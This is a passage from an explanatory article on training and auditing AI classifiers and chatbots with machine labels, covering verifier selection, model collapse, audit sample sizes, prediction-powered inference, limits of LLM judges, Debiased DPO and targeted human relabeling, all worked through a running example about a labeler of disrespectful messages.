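| Keeps half of all labels at random | 10,000 | 15,000 | 50% | Blunt means disrespectful |
| Keeps 90% of correct and 50% of wrong labels | 18,000 | 15,000 | 64% | Blunt messages are respectful |
| Shares the habit: keeps 50% of correct and 90% of wrong labels | 10,000 | 27,000 | 36% | Blunt means disrespectful |

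The verifier in the second row lets through half of the wrong labels and still reverses what the student learns about the group. To do this, it only needs to be somewhat better than chance on these messages, but the company can't check that from pseudo-labels alone.

Feng and colleagues tested selection on two tasks. In the first, a model calculated eigenvalues, numbers that summarize a matrix. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. The best of 50 candidate answers was that close for 60% of matrices, but the candidate the model ranked highest was that close for only 19%, no better than its usual answer. Training on 10 million unverified answers produced a model worse than the original, while training on answers selected by a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

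In the second task, Llama 2 wrote news summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries but selected them hardly better than chance, whereas selecting the summaries to which Llama 2 assigned the highest probability improved the model trained on them. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better verifier. The breakdown point, calculated with a sample of true answers, predicted the ranking of the selectors better than their writing ability did.

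Verification is usually worthwhile because checking an answer is easier than producing one. A program can test computer code in seconds, for example. Yes-or-no labels mostly lack this advantage. To check whether "disrespectful" is the right label, a verifier has to judge the message, which is the labeler's original task.

### Mostly wrong outside data

Selection alone can't supply a correct answer that the model never produces. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) therefore add answers from outside the loop. In each round, the model answers every prompt several times and a quality check keeps the correct answers. Prompts without a correct answer go to an outside source, whose answers enter the training data unchecked. They proved that the model's error can become as small as desired even if most outside answers are wrong, as long as some fixed share of them is right.

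The reason is that wrong answers don't accumulate much weight. Once the model has a reasonable chance of giving the right answer to a prompt, the check recognizes it and adds it to the training data in every later round. The number of rounds needed to get the error down to ε is at most about

log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1,

where α is the total weight of the outside answers in each round. With β at 10% and both ε and α at 1%, this is 74 rounds.

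In an experiment with school math problems, a small model from Google's Gemma 2 family started at 21.9% accuracy. After five rounds of training on its own unchecked answers, its accuracy fell to 15.3%. Keeping only correct answers raised it to 37.1%, and adding outside answers, half of them wrong, raised it to 43.8%. On a small set of programming problems, the outside answers made no clear difference.

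The proof assumes a check that never makes mistakes. For a disputed yes-or-no label, such a check would make the rest of the procedure unnecessary, because rejecting "disrespectful" would already show that the message is respectful. The result is much more useful for math and code than for the company's concept.

### When stricter selection backfires

Selection also changes which examples remain. Sheen and Zhou studied this effect in a linear regression in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026). In their setup, a model trained on real data answers new questions with some random variation, and a perfect verifier accepts answers within a set distance of the truth.

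Suppose the truth is 12, the model's estimate is 10 and the verifier accepts anything between 11.5 and 12.5. If the model's answers hardly vary, none passes, and the accepted data come only from questions on which the model was already nearly right. Retraining on these data teaches it little. If its answers vary widely, some fall fairly evenly around 12 and pull the next model toward the truth. When the model retrains all its parameters and enough samples pass, the error inherited from the first model shrinks roughly with the fourth power of

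accepted distance / typical variation.

Halving the accepted distance then cuts that error about 16-fold. But if developers retrain only some of the parameters, a stricter check can raise the total error. Mistakes in the frozen parameters add noise that the stricter check doesn't remove, and the check leaves fewer samples to average it out.

Something similar can happen with labels. If the labeler marked all 2,000 messages of affectionate teasing as disrespectful, a perfect verifier would reject every label and leave the student no examples of such teasing. If the labeler instead gave "respectful" a 5% probability for each message, and the company sampled each label from the labeler's probabilities, about 100 correct labels would pass.

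How much data developers generate per round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) trained models repeatedly on data filtered by a reward model. When the amount per round stayed constant, the models improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount usually prevented the decline, though not always under very long training.

Selecting data by a narrow standard can cause model collapse by itself. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider hospitals and banks that can check synthetic data only against their own small, unrepresentative records. In their mathematical model, each round keeps the generated examples closest to a local ideal and adds them to all the earlier data. Accumulating data this way would preserve variety without the selection step, but selection shrinks the data's variance toward zero at least as fast as an inverse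 power of the number of rounds. If that power were one-half, a hundred times as many rounds would cut the variance to a tenth or less.

The company would run this risk if a model wrote new messages and a filter kept those most like the 500 in the seed set. There is a 37% chance that the seed set contains no affectionate teasing, in which case the filter would remove it as poor data. Qiao and colleagues propose that institutions combine summaries of their data into a shared reference without exchanging the records. This reduced the loss of variety in their experiments, but a shared reference can protect a rare kind of message only if at least one participant has examples of it.

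## How should a small budget of new human labels be spent?

Suppose the company can pay for 500 new human judgments. Li and Cai proved that correct labels can expose an error that all the labelers share, but unlabeled data never does, so the new judgments can reveal errors that filters and votes among models cannot. The company could use them to audit the labeler, correct an estimate or a training run, repair the most doubtful labels, or rewrite its definition of "disrespectful".

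### What an audit can detect

A random audit of 500 messages would find about 20 errors. About 15 of them would be on blunt but friendly messages, and the company would notice this only if it counted errors by group.

Such a sample contains only about 25 blunt messages, too few to show whether the labeler gets most of them wrong. That determines whether a smoothing student reduces the labeler's errors in this group or adds to them. Checking 100 blunt messages would narrow the margin of error from about 20 percentage points to about 10, but a random sample would need 2,000 labels to include that many. Once the company suspects a group, it should therefore sample messages directly from that group.

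An audit that finds no errors is informative too. If the labeler's error rate is p, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When the error rate p is small, it takes about 3/p checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At an error rate of 5%, this means 59 checks, and at 1% it means about 300. If 300 checks turn up no errors, the rate is probably no higher than about 1%.

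These rules hold only for the population the company sampled. Suppose the labeler mislabels all affectionate teasing, which makes up 0.2% of messages, and nothing else. A random audit of 300 messages would still find no mistakes 55% of the time. Collecting 59 examples of such teasing by random sampling would take about 29,500 labels. Asking speakers of the dialect for examples would be far cheaper.

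Auditors who share the labeler's misunderstanding will miss its most important mistakes. If they also believe that curt messages are disrespectful, they will approve the 15 wrong labels on blunt messages and object to the 10 correct ones. They would report 15 disagreements instead of 20, and changing those 15 labels to match their answers would make the labels worse overall. The company should therefore ask the users who received the messages to judge them, without showing them the guidelines or the labeler's answers.

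Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, checked crowd workers' labels for anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. An outside expert labeled 120 comments without seeing the workers' answers. The expert agreed with the workers' majority label on 88% of the comments, and on 96% of those where the workers were unanimous. This is good evidence that the workers were careful. But the expert answered the same questions as the workers, so a fault in the questions would have affected both.

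### Correcting an estimate

The company may want to know what share of its chatbot's messages are disrespectful. The labeler marks 12% of the million messages that way, a very precise figure that may be wrong. The 500 audit labels give an unbiased figure that is much less precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by subtracting the bias that the audit measures:

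corrected share = machine share in all the data − (machine share in the audit − human share in the audit).

If the labeler's share is 3 points too high in the audit, the corrected share is 9%. With a million machine labels, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the difference between machine and human labels / number of audit labels).

When the two disagree on 4% of messages, that variance is 0.04 − 0.03², or about 0.039, and the margin is 1.7 points. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.082, and give a margin of 2.5 points. The company would need about 1,050 human labels to reach a margin of 1.7 points without the labeler.

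The method requires no assumptions about how the labeler works, but the audit must be a random sample of the same messages, and the labeler must not have trained on it. A labeler fits its training examples better than new ones, so its bias would look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) trains several versions of the labeler, each without part of the human labels, and uses the omitted part to correct that version. Every label is therefore used for both training and correction. This gave narrower intervals than reserving half the labels for correction.

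Subtraction can also make an estimate less precise. Suppose the chatbot improves until only 2% of its messages are disrespectful, while the labeler still makes the same mistakes on 4% of them. The corrected estimate again has a margin of 1.7 points, but the human labels alone now have a margin of only 1.2. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a multiplier λ that reflects how useful the machine labels are:

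human share in the audit + λ × (machine share in all the data − machine share in the audit).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the labeler. In the first example the best value is about 0.7, which narrows the margin from 1.7 to 1.5 points. For the improved chatbot the best value is about 0.3, and the margin of 1.1 points is barely narrower than with the human labels alone.

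Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found the same problem in real data. They estimated how the frequency of hate speech differed between online platforms, using 2,974 comments, of which 300 had human labels. With human labels alone, the typical error was 5.2 percentage points. Plain subtraction using the category chosen by each of three language models raised it to between 5.7 and 6.3. Replacing each chosen category with the model's probabilities lowered the error to between 4.8 and 5.8. When they also used the human labels to learn how to convert those probabilities into predictions, the error fell to between 4.7 and 4.8. A company that stores only its labeler's final answers therefore discards information that could make an audit more accurate with the same number of human labels.

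### How many human labels a judge can save

Machine labels can stretch a human budget only so far. If ρ is the correlation between machine and human labels, each human label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels used alone, however many machine labels the company adds. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved this for yes-or-no scores and then asked how large ρ can be. When a judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates succeeds, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

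Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of prompts and the judge is also wrong on 2%. Even if the judge flags every failure, it also flags an equal number of successes, so only half of its flags are correct and ρ² is about 0.49.

This limit doesn't apply yet, because the company's labeler agrees with people on 96% of messages and only 91% of the chatbot's messages are respectful. The 500 audit labels can be as useful as about 1,400. Once the chatbot improves to 98% respectful messages, the limit applies, and 500 labels are only as useful as about 630. Machine judges save the fewest human labels when the model being evaluated is better than the judge.

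High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that the judge will save human labels or rank chatbots correctly. If 2% of messages are disrespectful, a judge that flagged 2% of all messages at random would agree with people 96% of the time and save no labels. With 96% agreement and no correction, two chatbots would have to differ by more than 8 points for their order to be certain.

In experiments with a general-knowledge exam and a set of expert comparisons between chatbots, the saving stayed below a factor of two in almost every case. The exceptions came when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models date from 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates. Larger savings are possible where judging is easier than performing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two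 to four.

To compare two chatbots, the company would need audit labels for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not hold equally well for both. If blunt but friendly messages make up 5% of one chatbot's output and 20% of another's, the labeler's mistakes on them inflate the first chatbot's share of disrespectful messages by 3 points and the second's by 12.

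Guessing at a bias is riskier than measuring it. In one test from *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a method corrected a judge for favoring long summaries, although people also gave longer summaries higher scores. The correction reduced the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 52% to 43%.

### Correcting the training loss

The same subtraction can correct what a chatbot learns. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, let m be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the other one. The loss is

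log(1 + e^(−τ × m)),

where τ is again the price of moving away from the starting model. Minimizing the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed Debiased DPO for a large set of machine-labeled pairs and a small set of human-labeled ones. The AI judge also labels the human set, which shows where it goes wrong. Training then minimizes

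average loss on the machine-labeled pairs − average of w × (loss with the machine's label − loss with the human label),

where the second average runs over the human-labeled pairs and w is a weight. If the two labels agree, the difference is zero. If they disagree, it simplifies to −τ × m, with m measured for the machine's choice. Subtracting it adds w × τ × m to the loss, which pushes the chatbot away from the machine's choice.

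Mixing human labels into the machine-labeled data doesn't remove the judge's bias. Suppose that when a blunt reply competes with a padded one, users prefer the blunt reply 70% of the time but the judge picks it only 40% of the time. With 50,000 machine labels and 25 human labels on such pairs, the blunt reply still wins only 40% of the time in the mixed data. Repeating every human label a thousand times would raise this to just 50%. As in Dohmatob and colleagues' regression, training on both kinds of label produces a blend of the two, so some bias remains as long as any machine labels do. Debiased DPO instead estimates the whole gap between the judge and users and subtracts it: 40% − (40% − 70%) = 70%. If the judge and users disagree on 40% of these pairs, an estimate from 25 human labels has a margin of error of about 22 points.

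The weight w matters when the responses in the two sets come from different sources. It is the product, over the two responses in a pair, of

probability of the response in the machine-labeled source / probability of the response in the human-labeled source.

If blunt replies make up 10% of the machine-labeled responses and 5% of the human-labeled ones, each blunt reply in the human set gets a weight of about 2. When these proportions are unknown, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate their ratio. Weighting can't help with a kind of response that the human set lacks.

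Xia and colleagues tested the method with judges they had given a known bias. These judges agreed with the reliable labels only 63% to 67% of the time. Reliable labels made up 20% of the data. The table shows how often each chatbot won against a fixed comparison.

| Task and the judge's bias | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on reliable labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews; favors the response listed first | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
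| Summaries; favors longer ones | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue; favors text it would write itself | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

Debiasing closed 29% to 55% of the gap to a chatbot trained entirely on reliable labels. On summaries, debiasing with 10% reliable labels did about as well as mixing with 30%. Reweighting raised the win rate on summaries only from 74.0% to 74.6%, which is within the margin of error.

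The evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of the reliable labels in these experiments came directly from people. A sentiment model supplied them for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for the other two tasks. Both models also scored the results. A separate judge, GPT-6 Luna, confirmed the gain on summaries, but the gain it measured on dialogue was within the margin of error. Each result comes from a single trained chatbot.

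The company's position is much harder because its 500 human labels would make up 0.05% of the data, a hundredth of the smallest share tested. In the main theorem, the error due to scarce human labels shrinks with the fourth root of their number, so halving the error takes 16 times as many labels. Under stricter conditions, it takes four times as many. A flexible chatbot might also memorize the few disputed pairs, because the added term keeps falling as m falls. The theorem avoids this by assuming bounded rewards, but the company would need to hold back some human labels to check for memorization.

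### Which items people should judge

Random sampling uses most of the budget on messages that the labeler gets right. If the company knows that the labeler has trouble with blunt messages, it can use 100 labels on them and 400 on the rest, then weight each group's measured bias by its share of the data. This cuts the margin of error on the overall share of disrespectful messages from 1.7 points to about 1.1, and also measures the error on blunt messages to within 10 points.

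*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends this to individual items, sampling human labels in proportion to the models' remaining uncertainty. An item chosen with a one-in-ten probability counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be chosen. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased only if every item has some chance of selection, including those the models are confident about.

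For repairing training data, the best evidence comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*. A language model first labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by

score of the response labeled better − score of the response labeled worse.

A pair with a large positive gap is probably ordinary and correctly labeled. A large negative gap means the label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, so the method reverses the label without human review. People judge the doubtful pairs, whose gaps are just above the large negative ones. The next reward model trains on their answers, repeated several times, and on the machine labels with the largest positive gaps. After about five rounds, the final model relabels everything.

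On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Labeling the same number of random pairs barely helped. Each targeted label raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a random one on dialogue and 5 times as much on summaries. Chatbots trained on the repaired data did slightly better than those trained on all the human labels. Xu and colleagues think this is because their filter also removes noisy human judgments.

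Where the labels go is not enough by itself. In a separate test on the dialogue data, the reward model started at 75.0% accuracy.

| Version of the method | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% |
| Human labels, without repeating them or dropping doubtful machine labels | 75.8% |
| Full method | 87.7% |

In the running example, the smoothing student gives every blunt message a 60% probability of being disrespectful. The scattered mistakes contradict the student's predictions most strongly, so the method would reverse them automatically. The blunt messages rank next, so people might judge 500 of them instead of the 25 in a random sample. But even if the company counted each of those judgments four times, 2,000 correct labels would be too few to offset 30,000 wrong ones. They would be enough only after the company dropped the doubtful machine labels.

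This works because the labeler is inconsistent about blunt messages. If it marked all of them as disrespectful, the student would be confident too, and no reviewer would see them. Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by having people check a small sample of the pairs that the reward model finds easiest. If a consistent mistake affected 5% of those pairs, checking 59 of them would probably reveal it.

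A separate model can also pick out likely errors for people to review. *ACT as Human* (2025) reports that this saves up to 90% of the human cost with performance within 2%. That result depends on a training loss that corrects for how the reviewed labels are selected.

Selecting which items to label doesn't always help. Hakimi and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers on up to 530 labels and found that none of four methods for choosing the most informative comments was reliably better than choosing at random. Their results may differ from those of Xu and colleagues because Xu and colleagues used selection to find wrong labels in an existing dataset, while Hakimi and colleagues used it to decide which comments to label.

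People's corrections can also directly guide the language model that does the labeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrieved up to eight human-checked examples for each new comparison and put them in the model's prompt. If the company did the same, a few dozen blunt messages with corrected labels could influence the labels on all 50,000, provided that the search retrieved similar messages.

### When the definition was wrong

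Correcting labels one at a time is wasteful if the written definition caused the mistakes. To check whether it did, the company could have a careful reader apply the guidelines to the messages on which users and the labeler disagree. If the reader also calls "No, wrong cable" disrespectful, the guidelines are at fault, but if the reader calls it respectful, the labeler has misapplied them. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a similar check for online shopping data, which counts errors under each rule to find the definitions that need work. That check treats human reviewers as correct, though, so it would miss a rule that reviewers apply consistently but users reject.

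Hakimi and colleagues show how much a question's wording can affect agreement among annotators. In a pilot with one broad question about hostility, agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays them negatively. Agreement on a similar scale was 0.43 to 0.49. It was lower on the second question, which showed the researchers that annotators had more difficulty judging whether a portrayal was negative.

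The new wording changed the machine labels too. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of about 26,000 comments with the single question and 21.8% with the two questions. People flagged 21.7% of the comments in the test set, but the close match is partly luck. The researchers deliberately oversampled comments flagged with the single question for that set, so the true rate among all the comments is probably lower. Rewording didn't work for every model, as Qwen3.5 still flagged 30.6% with the two questions.

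Once the company has a better definition, applying it by machine is cheap. Hakimi and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent for each GPT-5.2 label and about eight cents for each crowd worker's label. At those prices, relabeling a million messages would cost about $1,100 by machine and $83,000 by hand. The company would also have to redo any seed judgments made under the old guidelines and test the result on fresh human labels that it hadn't used for tuning. Mu and colleagues used the same 518 responses for both tuning and testing.

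A new definition cannot settle a real disagreement among users, such as the one between groups A and B, so the company still has to decide whose standard to write down.

### What 500 labels buy

The possible uses differ enormously in how many of the 40,000 wrong pseudo-labels they could remove.

| Use of 500 labels | Wrong pseudo-labels left | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit, correcting only the errors it finds | 39,980 | Auditors judge as users would |
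| Review of 500 blunt messages, correcting only those | 39,700 | The company already suspects the group |
| The same review, then retraining without the doubtful machine labels and relabeling | Close to zero at best | The student extends the corrections to similar messages |
| New definition, then relabeling by machine | About 10,000 at best | The definition was at fault and the labeler follows the new one |

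Prediction-powered inference and Debiased DPO aren't in the table because they leave the pseudo-labels unchanged. They are better when the company needs a reliable figure or has to train before it knows what caused the errors.

A random audit directly removes the fewest mistakes, but it should come first because it is the only option in the table that can reveal a problem the company didn't suspect. It needn't use the whole budget. With 200 random labels, the company should find about eight errors, six of them on blunt messages. Another 100 labels on blunt messages would show whether the labeler gets most of them wrong and whether the guidelines caused the errors. The remaining 200 can be used to test the relabeled data. If 100 of those go to blunt messages and reveal no errors, the error rate on such messages is probably below 3%.
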